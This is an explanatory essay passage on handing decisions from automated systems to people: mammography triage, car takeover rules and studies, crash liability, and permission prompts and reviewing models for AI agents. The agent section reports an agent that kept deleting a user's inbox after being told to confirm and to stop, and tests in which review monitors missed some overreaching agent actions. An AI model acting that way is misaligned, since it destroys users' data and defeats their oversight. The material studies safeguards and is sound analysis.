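Deferral by an LLM doesn't necessarily involve a person at all. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small model proposes each step of a task, and if its uncertainty is above a threshold, a larger and more expensive model takes over, works out the step from scratch and has its choice carried out automatically. The arithmetic resembles Chow's, with a computing bill in place of a wage. This is a sensible way to save money, but a company that tells customers its system "defers when uncertain" should add to whom. (Agents that stop to ask a user for approval work differently.)

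### The Swedish mammography trial

The best test of a rule for dividing cases comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), an AI system scored the mammograms in one group, and the score determined how many radiologists would read them. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read those with low or intermediate risk, and two read those with high risk. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

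The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. The improvement held across ages and breast densities, but not for cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. In women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see, screening found 71.1% of cancers with AI and 60% without it (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

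The main outcome was the number of cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings or within two years after the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of ruling out a rate more than 20% higher with AI.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that reading workload fell by 44.3% and that about 90% of the examinations went to a single reader. These figures are consistent. Double reading of 100 examinations takes 200 readings. If 90 have one reader and 10 have two, the total is 110, a reduction of 45%.

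These are strong results for a rule that saves human effort, and a hospital could reasonably adopt it. But at least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial tested when to add a second reader and provides little evidence about when the AI could clear a woman by itself. It also can't show how much of the improvement came from sorting the examinations and how much from the AI's help in reading them.

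Earlier studies divided cases differently. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes a study by Balta and colleagues in which an AI scored examinations from 1 to 10. Single reading for scores up to 7 would have cut the workload by 32.6% without missing any cancer that the original screening had found. In a study by Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues, the AI removed the lowest-risk examinations before any radiologist saw them. This cut the workload by 17% but excluded 1% of the examinations with cancer.

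An AI score can also trigger extra human review. In ScreenTrustCAD, another trial, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a set level, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This catches some cancers that both radiologists miss, but it doesn't save either of them time.

### Confident mistakes

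All of these rules fail when a system gives a wrong answer with high confidence. One cause is unfamiliar input. A typical classifier divides 100% among a fixed set of answers, and training on ordinary cases doesn't make it divide that evenly when a case is unusual. A loan model trained on salaried employees may give a ship's cook who is paid by the voyage a 98% chance of default, because his bank account looks like that of someone who keeps losing jobs. The stated chance of error is then 2%, so nobody reviews the case.

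A system can also misjudge cases that look familiar. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied a model that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so models can learn to detect the tube instead. They then tend to miss the fluid in patients without a tube, who may be the ones who have not yet been diagnosed.

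Some systems defer to a person when an input is too different from the training data, as well as when confidence is low. That might catch the ship's cook, but probably not the patient without a tube, whose X-ray looks quite normal. Sending a random 1% of confident decisions to reviewers gives some extra protection. At 5 per review, this adds only 0.05 to the average cost of a confident decision, and it provides otherwise unavailable evidence about the cases the system doesn't defer. But a 1% chance of review is little help to the individual, who may have to contest the decision herself.

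### Unequal effects

Deferral can also widen the accuracy gap between groups. Jones and colleagues tested systems that answer only when confident on five sets of images and texts, divided into groups by the true answer and by a misleading feature such as the chest tube. Average accuracy rose on all five as the systems answered fewer cases. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering half the cases instead of all of them raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. On another, recognising hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell, because the model was more likely to be wrong about that group when it was confident.

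Passing cases to a fair reviewer doesn't necessarily make a system fair. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English as hateful or offensive than other tweets. The difference was 0.226 for the model alone and 0.03 for a simulated reviewer. When they combined the two by comparing confidence scores, it rose to 0.449, about double the model's. A different reviewer had a larger difference than the first, 0.084, but combining that reviewer with the model gave a smaller one, 0.151. Testing the model and the reviewer separately would not have revealed these results, so a company has to test the combination.

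The groups that a system defers more often face a different disadvantage. Sargeant and colleagues argue that lenders have less or poorer data on people they used to exclude, so these people receive a disproportionate share of uncertain predictions. They wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues think this could amount to indirect discrimination under British equality law. They would rather show the employee the uncertain prediction with a yellow warning flag than withhold it. They admit that it is unclear whether such flags improve decisions, and reviewers may just copy the machine's prediction. A frequently deferred group may also lose some privacy. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) warns that the pattern of deferrals in lending could reveal demographic information.

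Deferral rates don't have to differ between groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) looked at models that predict whether pupils will answer a question correctly. The models declined to predict in 19% to 22% of cases for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender. The rate rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger years to 22–29% in the older ones, most likely because older pupils get harder questions. Equal deferral rates don't guarantee equal accuracy, and developers seldom check both. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that the standard tests of human-AI cooperation leave out fairness, and that the standard tests of fairness in medical imaging leave out deferral.

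Jones and colleagues had more success by first training models to be about equally accurate for every group when answering all cases. They then found that having these models answer fewer cases helped every group. The training requires knowing which group each training case belongs to, which a bank may not have recorded or may not be allowed to record.

### Deferral changes the reviewer's job

A deferral rule also determines the mix of cases that reviewers see. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that three common methods defer rare kinds of cases disproportionately often. In a set of chest X-rays, collapsed lungs made up 3.2% of the training images. When the methods deferred about a tenth of all cases, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs. That is better than chance, but the machine still decided more than half of the collapsed lung cases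 without a person. In a set of galaxy photographs, the researchers made one type rare in training, and that type then made up about 90% of the images deferred by two of the three methods.

In one experiment, 226 people sorted 150 galaxy photographs into smooth and non-smooth. Those who saw equal numbers of each got 72% of the smooth ones right. When 90% of the photographs were smooth, people got only 62% of the smooth ones right, even though the photographs came from the same collection. The same thing happened in reverse when most of the galaxies were non-smooth. One possible explanation is that people start to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers and switch, as students do in a multiple-choice test after five "B"s in a row. The evidence for that explanation is only exploratory. The participants were also paid to take part online and got no feedback, so trained loan officers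 may behave differently.

The reviewers' error rate in Chow's rule may depend on which cases the rule sends them. A bank that measured a 4% error rate on an ordinary mix of applications might find 10% on the deferred ones, and the right threshold would then be 15% instead of 9%. The bank should therefore measure the error rate on the cases its reviewers actually receive. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning reviewers that the mix may be lopsided, which would take little effort to try.

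## Handing over a moving vehicle or aircraft

A deferred loan application can wait until an employee is free, but a car keeps moving while its driver takes over. Whether the driver copes depends on how much warning she gets and what the car does in the meantime.

A handover on the road begins when the system detects a situation it can't handle, such as roadworks or missing lane markings. It issues a takeover request with a light, a sound or a vibration. The driver looks up, works out what is happening, and then steers, brakes or drives on. If she doesn't respond, a fallback runs, usually stopping the car automatically. Any of these steps can fail. The system may not detect the situation, the driver may act before she has understood it, and the car may stop somewhere dangerous.

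### Six levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineers' association, sorts driving systems into six levels by how much the human still has to do.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road constantly and steps in unprompted |
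| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions and can stop safely by itself | Need not respond |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Nothing |

Takeover requests matter most at level 3. At level 2 the driver has to notice problems herself and may get no warning. UN Regulation 171 classes driver control assistance systems as level 2. On a quiet motorway a level 2 car and a level 3 car can feel much the same, so a driver can easily relax more than the system allows.

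### The ten-second rule

Automated Lane Keeping Systems are level 3, and *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out in detail how they hand over control. The original regulation took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h. The amended version permits up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes while bringing itself to a stop. The system may run only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic.

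The driving system must issue a takeover request, or transition demand, before a planned event such as a motorway exit, early enough for the car to stop before the exit even if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a truck, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. It must also issue one immediately if a failure stops it from meeting the regulation, or if the driver unbuckles her seat belt or leaves her seat for more than a second.

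The system keeps driving after the demand. It may slow down, but it normally shouldn't stop yet. Within four seconds it must escalate the warning to include a vibration or something else the driver can feel. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which is an automatic stop with hazard lights on. The manoeuvre starts no earlier than ten seconds after the demand. The car normally brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared and aims for the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or its current lane.

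At 130 km/h, a car that kept its speed for the full ten seconds would travel about 360 metres, and braking would take another 160. The system therefore has to issue the demand at least 520 metres before a planned exit. It may not be able to detect something unexpected that far ahead.

So the car must wait at least ten seconds for the driver to take over before it starts to stop by itself, but she may reach a hazard sooner than that. If a load falls onto the road three seconds ahead, the system has to brake or swerve by itself. The arrangement is weakest when the car or the system has a severe failure, because the stop may then begin at once and the system may no longer be able to drive as the regulation requires. It must still try to hand over safely.

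The regulation also requires the car to monitor the driver. It must detect at least two signs that she is available, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, each within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise the system warns her, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. A manufacturer that used the maximum time allowed at every stage could let a driver sleep for about 55 seconds before the car started to stop. The car would still be driving itself, but at top speed it would travel almost two kilometres without a driver ready to take over.

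### How long drivers take

Ten seconds seems generous compared with most measured takeover times. In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) tested 32 BMW employees in a driving simulator. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and gave them a distracting task on a screen. After about a quarter of an hour at up to 120 km/h, the car in front swerved to reveal an accident in their lane, and the takeover request sounded. Half the drivers had five seconds before they would hit the wreck, and half had seven. The analysis covers 28 of the 32 drivers.

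| | 5 seconds' warning | 7 seconds' warning |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average peak acceleration | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Same, for people driving manually | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers given two more seconds reacted later. Those who steered spent about 1.4 of the extra seconds deciding, which left only 0.6 more for the manoeuvre.

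*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of such results, combining 129 studies, nearly all of them in simulators. The average take-over times in those studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within studies, across studies, and in a statistical model that combined both comparisons. All three methods showed that people took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover in the experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. Holding a device or doing a visual task slowed them down, and age had no consistent effect.

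The deadline drivers are given affects how quickly they take over, so the 2.72 seconds doesn't show that they need about three. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review in which drivers given 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds took 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds on average. An engineer who measures takeovers under a short deadline will therefore record quick responses, and may wrongly conclude that the deadline was long enough.

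In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) gave drivers no deadline for taking control. During simulated motorway driving, 26 people either read a newspaper or monitored the system, and were asked to take over when nothing was wrong. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Those who were reading took longer, and their times varied more. At the experiment's speed of 70 mph, the car would have travelled 800 metres before the slowest driver took control.

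Under Regulation 157, that car could have been stationary for about eight seconds by then. Louder warnings would probably have made the driver respond faster, and nobody in the experiment had any reason to rush. But the range matters more than the average for setting a limit, because a few people take far longer than most. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions happen among the unusually slow takeovers, which an average obscures.

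Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and concluded that no fixed warning time suits everyone. In one experiment they cite, young drivers without a distracting task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Warning too early can also do harm, because a driver who looks up and sees an empty road may treat the request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long each driver will need in the current situation and add a margin. A driver who is reading in heavy traffic might get fifteen seconds of warning, while one who is watching the road might get eight.

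That is a sensible goal, but it adds another prediction that can be wrong. A car that overestimates how alert its driver is would give her too little time to take over. It also can't give her fifteen seconds' warning of something its sensors detect only six seconds away. I expect the adaptive approach to work best for foreseeable limits, such as exits and mapped roadworks, with a fixed minimum warning time to protect against bad predictions.

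### Why a fast takeover can be a poor one

A driver can put her hands on the wheel almost by reflex, whether or not she knows what is beside her. Liang and colleagues cite findings that the time people take to get physically ready hardly changes from one situation to another, while the time they take to understand the traffic and choose what to do varies.

In Gold and colleagues' experiment, only a minority of the drivers who changed lanes looked over their shoulder first. The middle lane was empty, but if a car had been in the blind spot, some of these apparently successful takeovers could have ended in a crash. Three drivers with five seconds' warning stopped completely or swerved onto the hard shoulder when neither was necessary.

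People who had been driving manually all along went round the accident with less than half the acceleration of those taking over from automation, even though no alarm warned them. This contrast is more striking than the difference in acceleration between the five-second and seven-second groups, which could easily be due to chance, and the groups were small. Still, distracted drivers given seven seconds clearly lacked the understanding of the situation that the manual drivers already had.

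Zhang and colleagues selected their 129 studies for measuring takeover time, so most of the research can't settle how well drivers take over. A manufacturer that reports an average takeover time of two seconds tells its customers little about safety. It would be more useful to know how often drivers checked the next lane, how hard they braked, and how many would have hit something on a busier road.

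Regulation 157 partly addresses this. During a transition demand, taking hold of the wheel switches the system off only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive. But the driver can pass this test by looking mainly at the road ahead or by looking in the mirrors, and a driver can look at a lorry without yet realising that it is about to pull out.

### The UN's wider rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum approved two sets of rules for automated driving in general, Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that countries can write the technical regulation into their own law, while Regulation 185 lets them recognise each other's approvals. Both cover automated systems whether or not they rely on a person to take over. If a system does, it must check that the person is ready before handing over, and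 stop safely if she doesn't respond.

Regulation 185 does not yet apply. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that it was expected to take effect sooner, within about a month.

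Governments are already discussing changes to it. In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council submitted several proposals on handovers, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a database of regulatory documents. The system would reduce its control gradually as the driver took over, and could increase it again if the car began to move unsafely. The driver would have to be in a position to operate the controls and show an appropriate response, but could look at several relevant areas instead of only one. An early notice telling the driver to get ready would not count as the start of the handover period.

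These proposals fit the evidence well. A gradual transfer lets the system correct the harsh steering that Gold and colleagues saw, and a separate early notice gives the driver time to look around before she has to act. The driver and the system could steer in different directions during the overlap, so manufacturers would have to make it obvious who is in control.

### Bainbridge's ironies and Air France 447

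In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because they consider the human operator unreliable, but then leave that same operator to do whatever they couldn't automate. The remaining work usually consists of monitoring the system and taking over when it fails.

People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Taking over is also hard, because the operator has had little recent practice and lacks the detailed picture of the situation that comes from controlling it. Yet she needs more skill than usual, because something has gone wrong. Good automation can make this worse by compensating for a growing fault until it no longer can, so the operator learns of the problem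 only when it is already serious. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on operator training, since their operators get the least practice.

Air France flight 447 crashed on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigators, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure the Airbus A330's airspeed, the speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which happens when the nose is too high relative to the airflow and the wings lose lift.

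One of the two pilots on duty announced within seconds that he had the controls. He then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed by almost 3,000 feet and stalled. The blocked probes were working again within about a minute of the disconnection, but the crew never recognised the stall. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone aboard died.

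Much of this matches what Bainbridge described. The automation handed over control at night, near a storm, with unreliable instruments, and the pilots had no training in flying manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The result was disastrous even though the takeover was extremely fast and no takeover-time study would have counted it as slow.

But the pilots weren't occupied with another task, and lack of practice doesn't fully explain the crash. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computer treated it as invalid, and it could start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The two pilots' control sticks weren't linked, so neither could feel what the other was doing. The BEA also examined similar speed-probe failures on other flights, whose crews had kept control. Automation made the pilots' task harder, but better training and clearer instruments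 might have saved the aircraft. Bainbridge's argument is a reason to invest in handovers and doesn't prove that they can't work.

The outlook is more discouraging for cars than for aircraft. An airline can send its pilots to a simulator every few months, and an aircraft at cruising altitude usually has minutes to spare. A driver may go years without practising an emergency takeover and then have only seconds to make one.

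### Stopping safely and consulting remote staff

Level 4 vehicles avoid the sudden handover by stopping safely without anyone's help. Many robotaxi companies also employ remote staff to help when the car can't interpret a situation. A British paper for the UN working group, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person supplies information while the system continues to drive, from remote driving, in which the person operates the vehicle. A remote driver faces the same sudden handover as a driver looking up from her book, possibly with delayed video as well. A remote assistant can answer a question such as "Is this lane closed?" while the car waits.

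Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, relies on remote assistance. It told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Waymo estimates that over 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That figure covers the whole service, so it doesn't measure how much the remote staff contributed.

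Remote assistants' mistakes can still matter. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described a January 2026 case in Austin in which a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a question about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. A cautious system should defer, as the car did, but the assistant's answer was worse than the car's initial response, which was to stop.

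A shared remote team can also run out of capacity. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company says they crossed more than 7,000 that day, but some first asked staff for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that staff answered late and cars blocked the streets. Deferring loan files to human reviewers can create the same kind of backlog. A staffing ratio that works on an ordinary day may fail when one event causes cars across the fleet to request help at the same time.

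Pulling over to stop isn't always safe either, because a fallback that moves the car needs accurate information about its surroundings, just as a driver does. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres, because it had not detected that she was underneath. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors later abandoned the robotaxi business.

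On balance, level 4 with remote assistance seems a better design than level 3 for city streets, because it doesn't depend on a distracted person reacting within seconds. Companies can test for the design's remaining weaknesses and pay to reduce them. The UN rules still need updating, though, and the British paper suggests considering new requirements for how a vehicle should behave when it expects remote support and doesn't get it.

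### Who is responsible before, during and after

When a handover goes wrong, the driver and the manufacturer can each blame the other. The 2019 Japanese guidelines recommend deciding in advance who is responsible at each stage of the handover. The Conference toward AI Network Society also expects companies to explain to users when and how the system will hand over control, and to train them for it. Without this preparation, a contract that makes users responsible "after handover" may hold them to a task they never learned to do.

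The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision. The operator instead protects the technology and the company behind it by taking the moral and legal blame. In one of her examples, Air France 447, public accounts focused on the pilots' errors and paid less attention to the system that had left them unprepared.

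The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 fits her argument closely. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at night when an Uber test car hit her. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and had built in a one-second delay before hard braking to avoid false alarms. The system alerted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, 0.2 seconds before the impact, which was too late for any driver in the takeover studies to have responded usefully.

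But Vasquez had been looking at her phone, and her job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's safety assessment, its supervision of operators and its failure to guard against the inattention that automation encourages. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, but only Vasquez was convicted of a crime. It is reasonable to hold her partly responsible and also to think that Uber should have expected her attention to lapse when it paid her to watch a mostly reliable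 system alone for hours.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out in advance who is responsible for a car's driving. While an authorised system is driving, the person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", can't be prosecuted for how the car drives. The company behind the system answers to the regulator for its driving. The user keeps other duties, such as insuring the car. When the system issues a transition demand, her immunity lasts until she takes control or a set period runs out, and she is then legally the driver again. The government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

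This is much clearer than leaving everything to a court, and it protects someone who needs several seconds to look up. It may give less protection to someone who reacts quickly. Suppose the Act's transition period is ten seconds, but a woman grabs the wheel after two and swerves into another car. She has legally become the driver before understanding the traffic. A court could take the circumstances into account, but her safest legal course might be to wait, even when reacting early would help.

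### Making the manufacturer liable

One reply to Elish is that unfair blame is a legal problem, which the law can solve by making manufacturers pay for harm that occurs while their system is driving and for harm caused by a badly timed handover. Manufacturers would then have good reason to give longer warnings and monitor drivers properly, and they can change the design, unlike drivers. Mercedes-Benz has said that it accepts responsibility for its level 3 system when the system is in use and working as intended.

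Liability then depends on when the system stops being "in use". In 2022 America's road safety regulator, NHTSA, reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using the Autopilot driver-assistance system had hit stationary emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had given up control less than a second before the impact. Under a rule that made whoever was in control at the moment of the crash liable, the drivers would have been liable. The manufacturer's liability therefore has to continue after the handover for at least as long as a person needs to regain an understanding of the road. Even then, a manufacturer might try to limit its liability by asking drivers to take over too often, and drivers would learn to ignore the requests.

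Any such rule needs a reliable record of who was in control and when. Regulation 157 requires the car to store data on the interactions between system and driver. Paying compensation doesn't settle who is criminally responsible, as Vasquez's case shows.

American juries have reached different verdicts on Tesla's responsibility for crashes. In October 2023, a California jury cleared the company over a fatal crash that the plaintiffs blamed on Autopilot. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash in Florida. The driver had been using Autopilot, bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and drove through a junction into a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added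 $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the award in February 2026.

Both cases concerned level 2 systems, where the driver is supposed to watch the road throughout. The Miami jury accepted that the driver was mostly to blame but still held the manufacturer liable for its part. The manufacturer of a level 3 system tells customers that they may look away, so it would have a harder time arguing that the driver alone was at fault.

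## When software agents stop and ask

If a driver ignores a takeover request, the car has to act within seconds, but a software agent can usually wait. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes such agents as acting through tools that let them do things such as run code or send messages. An agent asked to book a trip may take dozens of steps as it opens websites, compares prices, fills in forms and pays.

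Most of an agent's steps are harmless, but a few can't be undone, and the user may be away when the agent reaches them. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes an agent that continues after the user closes her computer and pauses when it needs her. She is the operator, but when she returns she has to work out what the agent has already done. Waiting can also cause problems, since a fare may rise overnight, and an agent that stops halfway can leave her with a flight and no hotel.

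Telling an agent to ask first isn't enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. It is safer to have the software around the model hold an action back until the user responds.

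### What makes an agent ask

The usual triggers for stopping to ask are spending money, deleting, sending, entering passwords and unclear instructions. Companies handle the same trigger quite differently, as a comparison of OpenAI's page, Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* shows.

| Trigger | ChatGPT | Gemini in Chrome | Claude in Chrome |
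|---|---|---|---|
| Spending money | Asks for confirmation in the chat | Hands the final payment to the user | Doesn't make purchases |
| Deleting | Asks if the action is hard to reverse | Asks before changing the user's data | Doesn't delete permanently |
| Sending a message | Asks, unless the user has allowed it in advance | Asks | Depends on the approval mode |
| Entering a password | Opens a secure form that the model can't read | Asks to use a saved login | Asks before entering sensitive information |

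A second model checks the page for signs of fraud before ChatGPT shows the sign-in form. The user can also inspect the web address.

When instructions are unclear, a software agent asks an ordinary question in the chat. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases). It also stopped to clarify vague requests (13%) and to get approval for an action (11%). Most of its questions were about what the user wanted or knew and could not be answered with a simple yes or no.

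### Three designs

In the most cautious design, the agent asks the user about every action. In the manual mode of Claude in Chrome, the user can allow an action once, allow everything on that website, or deny it. She has a lot of control, but as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out, she can't start a large task and walk away.

In a second design, whether the agent asks depends on the risk category of the action. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings that range from always asking to allowing everything, with intermediate settings that let the agent read or take low-risk actions without asking. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, the company's agent asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. Users can easily predict when such agents will ask, but the categories are crude. Many of these rules treat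 reading as safe, although an agent that reads someone's bank records may do more harm than one that adds a dentist's appointment to their calendar.

In the third design, another model checks the actions and passes on only the doubtful ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder without a check, because the user can review and reverse the edits. For most other actions, the second model checks what the action would really do and whether the user authorised it. If the user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and it tries to delete shared copies of the code, the model blocks the deletion because the request was vague and the loss would be permanent. The agent then looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it has to go back to the user.

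OpenAI uses a similar check in Codex, its programming agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a restricted area where Codex may act freely. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. The reviewing model approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those seven, so users had to answer three questions instead of 720.

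The drawback is that some bad actions get through. Anthropic tested its check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17%. The fast first stage alone missed 6.6%, but it also blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding a slower second stage reduced false alarms to 0.4% but let more of the dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission.

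Yan compared all three designs with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed every action. A second reviewed only the ten that a model had picked out, including all seven excessive ones. The third began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money. The first group blocked 60% of the excessive actions, the second 54% and the third 40%.

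The third group did worst mainly because its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then said yes, and an "ask" rule protects people only if they sometimes say no. When the agent proposed adding $12 travel insurance that nobody had requested, 61% of those asked in this group agreed, compared with 35% of the people who were asked to approve every action. The exact differences between the groups are uncertain because the money wasn't real and Yan recruited part of the third group later.

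### What users do with the prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably safe, and a careful reader would approve those too, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. A better test of their care is whether they notice dangerous requests.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these requests, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers' own work was not at risk, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. Even so, a careful user would have to do several times better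 than the testers to match the check.

Some people also notice that they pay less attention over time. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they had become less careful, and a fifth approved by default. About three-quarters looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

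Experienced users more often let an agent work without approving each step, but they also interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's autonomy study, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving steps to monitoring the work. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Programmers can also test code before releasing it, whereas someone whose agent sends a bad email can't catch the mistake first.

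Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. That is encouraging, although a count of questions doesn't show whether the agent asked the right ones at the right time.

These figures date from when Claude Code asked for approval by default. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default on most of its individual and team plans, so approval habits may have changed since early 2026.

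### Why more prompts can mean less protection

A user who has clicked "allow" forty times without incident learns to assume it is safe, and may stop reading the prompts or turn them off. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, 80 of which involved users who had approved everything automatically.

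In 31 of the 290 reports, including some of those 80, the prompts gave the user too little information. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but its effect depends on the code in that file. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that sometimes the missing fact isn't in the action at all. A prompt to book a hotel for Monday night looks sensible unless the user remembers that her flight lands on Tuesday.

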